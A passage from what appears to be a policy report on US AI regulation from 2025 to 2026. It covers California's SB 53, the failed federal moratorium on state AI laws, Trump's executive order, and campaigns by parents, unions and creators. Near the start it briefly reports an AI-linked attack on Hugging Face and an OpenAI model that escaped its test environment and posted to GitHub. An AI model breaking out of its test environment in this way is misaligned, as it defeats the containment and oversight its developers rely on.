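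The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more likely to require a report. It covered incidents that gave clear evidence of increased danger even if nobody was hurt, including a model acting without a user's request. Because the final New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same definitions as California's, they may have the same gap.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It let them examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto it, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said that the federal government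 should regulate AI instead.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not a separate incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

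California has since begun to restore some of the oversight that it dropped from SB 53. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems and create a state register of auditors, which must be ready by 2029. However, SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to have an audit. OpenAI supported both new laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

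## The fight to stop Congress overriding state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a provision that would have barred states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their new AI laws if Congress had kept it. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt at preemption failed that December. Both times, groups worried about catastrophic risk were part of the winning coalition, whose other members mostly cared about other issues. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the coalition could not stop.

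### A ten-year ban inside the budget bill

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024 to give Congress time to write national ones. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. Goodwin's *Federal AI moratorium dies on the vine* (2025) reports that it would have stopped more than 1,000 pending state bills. The package passed the House by a single vote, and the moratorium got little public discussion, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill. She said she would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it.

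Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with federal money out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on grants. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on Senate rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

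Cruz's procedural fix created a political problem because the $500 million would have gone into BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme that pays for internet access, much of it in rural areas. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the text let the government take back BEAD grants it had already awarded and reissue them with the new condition attached. Cruz disputed this, but advocacy groups spread the warning, and some Republican senators began to worry about their states' broadband money.

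By the end of June the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, rallied more than 140 organisations against it. Unions and faith groups also lobbied senators, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Anthropic also lobbied against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei criticised it in the *New York Times*, which annoyed the White House, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

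Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium on state AI laws as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. Federal lobbying reports do not show how much the companies spent lobbying for it.

### The compromise and its collapse

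Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the most vocal Republican critic. Her state had laws protecting children and artists from misuse of AI, and many of its musicians feared that companies would copy their voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some such laws. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

The deal lasted about a day. Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, recounts how it collapsed on Monday 30 June. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts around Trump, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of his *War Room* show to attack the "AI amnesty". Bannon then phoned Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she backed out. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes advocacy groups warning meanwhile that Tennessee would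 still lose its protections through a loophole in the compromise. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the provision was "not acceptable", and an hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove it. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, soon joined them.

| Stage | Likely votes for removing the moratorium | Result if the Senate had voted then |
|---|---|---|
| After the weekend deal | 49 (47 Democrats and allies, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul) | Moratorium stays |
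| Blackburn withdraws, Monday 8 p.m. | 50 | Moratorium probably stays, since a tied amendment fails |
| Collins joins, later that evening | 51 | Moratorium goes |
| Actual vote, Tuesday about 4 a.m. | 99 | Moratorium goes |

These numbers are Nguyen's. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels, which would make Blackburn's vote decisive. On either count, the moratorium came within a vote or two of surviving.

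### Why the vote was 99 to 1

Once Collins had joined, Republicans who supported the moratorium could expect to lose. Their remaining hope was that Trump would publicly ask them to keep it. Lobbyists heard that a statement would come at 1 a.m., but none came. Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Without the president's backing, a vote for the moratorium would have angered governors, parents and Bannon's listeners without saving the measure.

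Cruz voted to remove his own provision. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to the Ars Technica report *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, but this is little evidence that he supported the moratorium. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

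The legislative process made it easier for Republicans who favoured preemption to give in. Trump wanted the package by 4 July, senators had been voting all night, and the bill still had to go back to the House, where Greene's vote might matter. They could reasonably decide that preemption wasn't worth risking the tax cuts for. Cruz later said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. The vote count suggests he was right, though he had an obvious motive for saying so.

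### How much the catastrophic-risk groups contributed

Republican aides and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had changed the outcome of the vote. Davis boasted that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 contacts per senator, which is not many for a national campaign. Demand Progress said it had driven more than 100,000 people to warn Congress, though that figure covers several campaigns on AI. If numbers alone had decided the vote, the progressives should have had more influence. But Bannon and Davis could reach Republican primary voters, and Davis could text the president.

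Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. She had opposed the moratorium before the deal, and the complaints about the loophole gave her another reason to oppose it again. In her statement, she accused large technology companies of exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and on the Senate floor she praised states for protecting children and entertainers. She did not mention catastrophic risk on either occasion. Nguyen and Woolf do not credit scientists with any part in the outcome.

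The safety groups contributed mainly by organising. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to arrange the letter from 260 state lawmakers, and Encode worked with Demand Progress and the Technology Oversight Project to track senators' positions and mobilise constituents. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that some members of the coalition would not have found each other without active coordination. This is plausible, since bereaved parents and AI researchers usually have little contact, but an organiser would be expected to say so.

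Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events had gone "basically" as Bannon and Davis described. He is a more convincing witness because his group could have claimed some of the credit. On the Monday, the editor of Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, had complained that the safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* opens with his embarrassment at being wrong within a day. The safety groups probably helped to keep the opposition informed and united, but the reporting doesn't identify a senator whose vote they changed.

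### The case for one national rule

The industry's best argument is that a company trains a frontier model once and then offers it everywhere, so a rule in one large state affects users in all the others. California's legislature could decide which models people in Tennessee get, even though they can't vote in California's elections. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* therefore argues to conservatives that the choice is between a standard from Congress and one from California. It points out that Republicans accepted this reasoning for cars when they voted to overturn California's permission to set stricter emissions limits. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop states from imposing their rules on one another.

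Different state laws can also be expensive to follow. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals. A 12-person company that sells hiring software might need a different audit and notice in each of 20 states. At $30,000 a state, that would cost $600,000 a year, which could ruin the company but which Microsoft could easily afford. A patchwork of laws can therefore protect the biggest companies from competition, as supporters of the moratorium argue in Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*. The National Small Business Association backed the moratorium along with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Supporters also argued that the burden would help Chinese developers, who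 do not have to follow 50 states' laws.

Catastrophic risk may be the AI issue that most needs a national rule. An engineered pathogen would spread across state borders, and the federal government has weapons scientists and classified intelligence that no state can match. Someone who takes the risk seriously could reasonably want the federal government, rather than California, to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

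These are good arguments for a federal law, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. UnHerd (2025), which opposed it, accepted that preemption might make sense alongside a comprehensive federal system. Companies would have had less reason to support such a system once the state laws were gone. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo child-protection laws her state had just passed, and that its legislature would not meet again for two years.

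The argument about small companies applies much better to laws on hiring or lending than to laws on frontier models. The California, New York and Illinois laws exempt small developers from most requirements, and one compliance team could handle all three. The argument about China is mainly an objection to strict rules, since a demanding federal law could slow American companies too.

Thezvi also argues that Congress could wait until a state law caused real trouble before overriding it, just as companies often tell states to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI. Another option is a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A floor would keep stricter state laws in force, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

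### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. Trump publicly told Congress to put preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, or to pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to do so. That autumn, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, would spend at least $10 million on advertising for federal rather than state rules.

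The coalition quickly re-formed. Weaver and Cease recount in *2025's most notable state AG activity by the numbers* that 36 attorneys general from both parties sent Congress a joint letter warning about the risks of AI to children. Governors as different as California's Gavin Newsom and Florida's Ron DeSantis also opposed preemption. In early December Scalise announced that the defence bill would not include it. In *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credits parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers, but he speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was part of the campaign.

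This fight never reached a recorded vote, so nobody can say how close it was. The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have had to win over several Democrats, which they had not needed to do in July.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the defeat on asking for preemption twice without offering a meaningful federal standard. That seems right, since a serious offer on child safety might have won over some parents' groups, and a testing requirement might have tempted some safety groups. Revanur told Qureshi that the industry and the White House disagreed about how much to concede and so never made an offer that could split the coalition. Opponents did not have to agree on an alternative, which would have been much harder for them. Amba Kak makes a similar point in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's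 defeat may signal a new political era*.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump already had a draft executive order as an alternative. Republicans in Congress had persuaded him to hold it back while they looked for a suitable bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, another Ars Technica report. He signed the order on 11 December, soon after the defence-bill attempt failed.

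An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the state laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. The order instead pressured states through lawsuits, grants and agency statements, but officials were slow to carry it out. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that agencies missed all three main deadlines on 11 March.

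| Instruction | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws | It did so in January 2026. The department joined one company lawsuit in April and supported another in August |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws by 11 March | It had published no list by 24 April |
| The Commerce Department ties leftover broadband money to states' AI laws by 11 March | It missed the deadline. About $20 billion was still on hold in June |
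| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains by 11 March when federal law overrides state AI laws | It proposed a statement on 1 July |
| White House advisers recommend a federal law | They published a four-page framework on 20 March |

The first lawsuit concerned Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered software used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against a rule about publishing safety plans. A federal court paused enforcement three days later, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance firm. On 14 May, before the court had ruled on the law, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The state had amended the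 law before, so the suit was probably not the only reason.

The FTC then proposed a statement that federal law "impliedly preempted" laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado no longer had that law by then, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

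The White House had more success opposing catastrophic risk legislation in Utah with a one-sentence memo. HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called it "an unfixable bill". Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes a letter of protest to Trump from over 50 Republican legislators in 22 states, which pointed to the executive order's exemption for child safety. Safety campaigners bought billboards attacking Sacks. The Utah House set the bill aside without a final vote, and Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center blamed the confusion the memo had caused among legislators.

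After the order, Democratic states mostly kept legislating, and New York and Illinois both completed their frontier AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reports that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. That omits the Colorado case, though there the administration had joined a company's suit rather than starting its own. None of the cases described here challenged a law on catastrophic risk.

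### Why the coalition could stop a bill but not an order

To stop Congress overriding state AI laws, the coalition needed only enough Republican senators to join the Democrats. It had allies in both parties, local officials whom senators respected, and parents whom few politicians wanted to oppose on television. The same support would not have been nearly enough to get a federal safety law past every point where it could be blocked.

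A bill's failure is usually weak evidence of its opponents' influence, but the July 2025 moratorium is an exception. It had passed the House, satisfied the parliamentarian and reportedly won the president's approval, and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Without organised opposition, it would probably have become law. The defence-bill attempt was further from passing and might have failed even without much of a campaign against it.

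The president can issue an executive order without Congress, so the coalition could not stop one by withholding votes. Access to Trump mattered instead, and the industry had plenty of it. In May 2026 he backed away from a different AI order, which the industry disliked, after calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Davis had also reached Trump, in July 2025, but had only asked him to say nothing, which is much easier than persuading a president to drop his own policy.

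The coalition's victories in Congress still limited the order. A statute would have suspended the California law everywhere at once, whereas the order left officials to fight one state at a time with uncertain legal arguments. The order worked best where legislators belonged to Trump's party or already doubted their own law. In January 2027 Democrats take control of the House, where sponsors are rewriting the leading AI bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Companies that want a single national rule will then need votes from Democrats, who have little reason to give up state laws without strong federal ones in return.

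## Alliances with parents, unions and creators

Parents, unions and creators helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Each group has also campaigned for its own AI laws, and between 2024 and 2026 the three groups won more than a dozen, mostly in California. Safety groups have gained supporters from these alliances, but none of the laws their allies have won so far deals with catastrophic risk or includes a rule on frontier models.

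### Parents and the first chatbot laws

Bereaved parents can give legislators a firsthand account of what a product did to their own child, which polls and scientists cannot provide. On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons, who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, 14, had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

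Both families had also sued, which does not require a legislative majority. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. By March, at least seven families had sued OpenAI, according to EPIC (2026).

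California's legislature had passed two chatbot bills shortly before the Senate hearing, so the testimony cannot explain their passage. On 13 October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI. It also lets people sue if a company's failure to comply leads to harm, as CTV News reported. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the bots could foreseeably do things like encourage self-harm. Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors. Lobbyists for OpenAI and the main industry groups had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

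### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

After the governor vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, blamed the industry in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and took a similar proposal to the voters. California lets citizens put a law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures, which avoids the governor's veto. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, whichever got more votes would win, so the one with weaker rules could have cancelled the one with stronger rules.

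On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the strongest measure of its kind in the country. The merged measure included age checks, parental controls, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. But CalMatters reported that it dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also replaced families' right to sue with enforcement by the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

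Other advocates were angry about the terms and how Common Sense Media had reached them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports a complaint from John Bennett, who runs a technology project at the campaign group Common Cause, that Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together. Bennett also feared that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to strengthen the measure later. In a letter to legislators, Common Cause (2026) and its allies warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. Steyer answered that he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted.

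Encode AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, sided with the critics. On 12 February, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay issued a joint statement welcoming OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure (Fairplay, 2026). They said parents and civil society groups had been ready to oppose it. In March, a wider coalition was still asking OpenAI to withdraw it fully.

The fight then moved to the legislature, which passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, by 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other laws on children and technology (Jocelyn Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The law's main requirements, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, are that companies assess a companion chatbot's risks before releasing it, hire independent auditors and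 set up a way to report incidents. Families can sue over several kinds of violation, including a failure to tell parents about a credible threat of self-harm.

Adam's Law gives some support to both sides of the argument over the ballot measure. It kept the age checks and audits that OpenAI had accepted in January, which suggests that Steyer's deal made them easier to pass. But it restored the right to sue that Steyer had given up, and OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway. The critics who held out for more seem to have been right that OpenAI would accept a right to sue, though nobody knew that in January.

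OpenAI's decision to negotiate was a sharp change from 2025, when it supported a national approach that would override state laws. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the talks, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that Google has helped write chatbot bills in several states while trying to exempt some of its main products.

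Some critics think these laws will not protect children much. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many copy age checks and bans that did not work for social media. Ambrose accepts that chatbots can harm children but prefers different remedies, namely parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

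### Child safety in Congress

Parents have had much less success in Washington, although very few members of Congress vote against their bills. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package of its own child-safety bills by a large bipartisan majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A week earlier, Senator Blumenthal had called the House's version of the act "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

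The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's version of the Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, some of which covered AI chatbots. Several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In October the House and Senate still had not agreed on a text, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age for social media to a compromise after the midterms (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

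Both chambers could therefore vote for children's safety while blocking each other's bills. Members could tell parents they had voted for one version, and few voters would know which chamber had caused the delay. If parents can't easily get a bill through Congress, an AI safety group that joins them can't expect the parents' popularity to be enough to pass a more controversial rule.

### Unions and AI at work

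Unions have members who vote, strike and volunteer in campaigns. They also have a good deal of money, so their victories are weaker evidence than the parents' victories that other assets can replace money. Their AI demands mostly concern employers. They want firing decisions to be made by a person, and they want limits on surveillance and some protection against replacement by machines.

For several years Newsom vetoed bills that unions cared about. In 2023 and 2024 he rejected a Teamsters-backed requirement for a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, saying existing regulation was enough. The 2023 bill had passed both chambers with very few votes against. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which restricted the use of automated systems to manage workers, partly because he thought its requirement to notify workers was too broad.

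In February 2026 union leaders warned Newsom that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. By the end of September he had signed seven of the nine AI bills on their list, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Liz Shuler, president of the main national union federation, the AFL-CIO, praised the new laws, but her spokesman said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

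The most important bill was SB 947, a revised version of SB 7. It stops employers from disciplining or firing workers on the basis of AI without human oversight and supporting evidence. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of the bills, lists others that require more information about layoffs caused by AI, ban systems that infer workers' emotions, and ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed bills to stop the state university system from replacing faculty with AI and to require companies to label AI-generated performers, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

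Newsom signed seven of the nine bills, which is close to his usual rate. In recent years he has vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him, so he would typically have vetoed one or two out of nine. The count also leaves out union bills that died in committee. The change from the year before is better evidence of influence, especially his signature on a new version of a bill he had vetoed. The unions' threat is a plausible reason for the change, but public worry about jobs had also grown, and the sponsors had rewritten the bill.

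Unions have supported rules on catastrophic risk without making them a priority. Several backed SB 1047 and SB 53, but none of the bills on the federation's September list concerns catastrophic risk. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, sounded like a safety researcher could have when she said that regulation should ensure "we're controlling this technology, not being controlled by it", but she was talking about managers' use of software.

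### Creators in the United States

Famous performers can get press coverage at will, and their demand is easy to explain. They want companies to ask permission, and usually to pay, before copying a voice, a face or a body of work. Actors first won this through a 2023 strike by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which lasted 118 days and ended with a contract that required studios to get consent for digital copies of actors.

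Laws on likeness followed quickly. Tennessee's legislature voted unanimously in 2024 to protect people's voices from AI imitation. That September, California Governor Newsom signed two of SAG-AFTRA's own bills, which covered digital copies of living and dead performers. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that the union had also endorsed. The union's support evidently had much more influence when its members' own work was at stake.

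Creators have found it harder to win a national law. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress did not pass it in either year. Creators have done better in court over copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated books. But the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement did not give authors a general right to payment.

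### The British copyright fight

British artists lost a vote on AI and copyright even though their campaign had more famous supporters than almost any other on AI. The government had proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, responded with an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. More than 400 people signed a letter supporting the amendment, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa.

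In May and June 2025 the Lords voted four times for versions of the amendment, each time by more than 100 votes. The Commons, where the government had a very large majority, removed it every time. Ministers argued that they should finish their review of copyright before making a law. The unelected Lords can delay a bill but by convention give way in the end, and the bill became law on 19 June without the amendment. Kidron's supporters won a requirement that the government publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

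The government has since retreated from its plan. In December 2025 it disclosed that only 3 per cent of responses to its consultation had favoured the opt-out, although people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public. In March 2026 it published the report, said it no longer had a preferred option and put off changing the law. British law generally requires permission to copy work for commercial AI training, so creators benefit from the delay. They failed to win a disclosure rule but helped to stop an exception that AI companies wanted. This is another case in which the status quo advantage worked against the industry.

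### Why some campaigns won

| Ally | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | SB 243 (2025) and Adam's Law (2026), California | Signed |
| Parents | AB 1064, California, 2025 | Vetoed |
| Parents | Kids Online Safety Act, Congress | No agreed text by October 2026 |
| Unions | Self-driving truck bills (2023, 2024) and SB 7 (2025), California | Vetoed |
| Unions | Nine AI bills, California, 2026 | Seven signed, two vetoed |
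| Creators | Likeness laws in Tennessee and California, 2024 | Signed |
| Creators | Disclosure of training data, Britain, 2025 | Lords approved, Commons rejected |

The most useful comparisons are between campaigns by the same ally. AB 1064 and SB 243 reached the same governor on the same day, after the same deaths, so identifiable victims can't explain why he signed only SB 243. That bill required companies to add safeguards to a product, while AB 1064 might have made them lose most of their young users. The creators' results fit this pattern. A likeness law forbids something most AI companies don't need to do, but a list of training data could expose a company to claims from thousands of copyright owners.

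Adam's Law is a partial exception, because it is demanding and passed almost unanimously. By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits from several families and the prospect of different rules in dozens of states. A company in that position may prefer a strict law that it helped to write. The victims still mattered, since without them there would have been no lawsuits or political pressure.

Organised membership explains the unions' results less well, because Newsom knew how many members they had when he vetoed their bills in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2026 he was about to leave office and wanted something that unions could give him. Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules have no comparable bloc of voters to offer, so they would need the unions to use some of this influence for them.

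### What catastrophic-risk rules gained

The allies of catastrophic-risk advocates mostly made separate deals. The audits, risk assessments and incident reports in Adam's Law all concern harm to children. Governor of California (2025) included SB 53 in the announcement of that year's child-safety bills, but SB 53 was already a separate law with its own sponsors. CalMatters reported in January 2026 that someone had proposed a ballot initiative to give a state commission power to stop AI development over suspected catastrophic risk. The deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media did not include that proposal. Utah's HB 286 combined frontier safety and child protection, but the White House helped to defeat it.

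Yet Adam's Law revived several of the tools that advocates had lost in earlier fights:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Harm to children |
| Risk assessment before release | Required | Published summary | Required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | Required |
| Lawsuits over harm | By the state | No new liability | By families, for some violations |

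California's politicians and the largest AI companies therefore do not always object to these tools. This weakens the claim that AI audits are impractical, though it is much easier to check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a crisis line than whether a model could escape human control.

Parents have sometimes supported rules on catastrophic risk in return. In December 2025 more than 150 of them, including some whose children had died, wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign New York's RAISE Act without changes. The act would have done little about the products that had harmed their families. Hochul insisted on changes anyway, and nobody has shown that the letter softened them.

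### Broad and narrow coalitions

Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation favour broad coalitions. They work on children's safety and deepfakes as well as frontier models, and have helped bring parents, state legislators and researchers into the same campaigns. Their best argument is that most voters approve of testing frontier models but few will act on it, while a parent who has lost a child may spend years lobbying. Working together also builds trust that a safety group can call on later, as the letter to Hochul suggests. Nick Penniman of Issue One also accepts starting with children's safety as a step towards broader oversight.

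Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has argued instead that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because hiding that fear behind more respectable concerns makes it seem less serious. ControlAI follows this approach in Britain and has recruited MPs and peers, which shows that the subject doesn't scare off every politician. But focusing on extinction hasn't yet produced a law there.

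A broad campaign can also lose its original demand without anyone deciding to drop it. The spring 2026 appeal to Democrats to refuse the industry's help, which left out catastrophic risk, may be an example. Bennett's complaint about Steyer points to the risk that one member of a coalition will deliberately make its own deal. He was worried for other child-safety groups, whose aims were close to Steyer's. A group worried about engineered pathogens could expect even less from a deal about chatbots for teenagers.

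Putting both demands into one bill might not prevent this. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 85 support chatbot rules for children and 45 support testing frontier models. If 20 of the members who oppose testing would accept it to get the chatbot rules, a combined bill passes with 65 votes. But if a committee chair can offer the chatbot rules separately, those 20 no longer have to accept testing, and the testing bill fails with 45 votes. Companies that dislike testing have a strong incentive to support the separate chatbot bill, and the parents have little reason to refuse it.

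Safety groups therefore gain more from an ally's promise to support a second bill than from a clause in the first, if the ally keeps the promise after its own bill passes. Unions are probably the hardest to hold to such a promise, because they have many other bills to pursue. Parents may be easier, since the same few companies make both the chatbots and the frontier models, and Adam's Law already gives parents a reason to keep watching how those companies test their products.

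## The 2026 elections

In the 2026 elections, groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent more on federal campaigns than the industry groups opposing them. Most of the Democrats backed by the pro-regulation groups won in November, and most of the Republicans lost. Industry-backed candidates also did badly in close races. But it was a landslide year for Democrats, and candidates' party explains the results much better than which side of the AI debate backed them.

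### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the main industry network, began in August 2025. Gage lists its largest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, also at $25 million. It wants one federal law to override state AI laws. It is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour strict rules and rewarding friends in both parties. So Leading the Future runs one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

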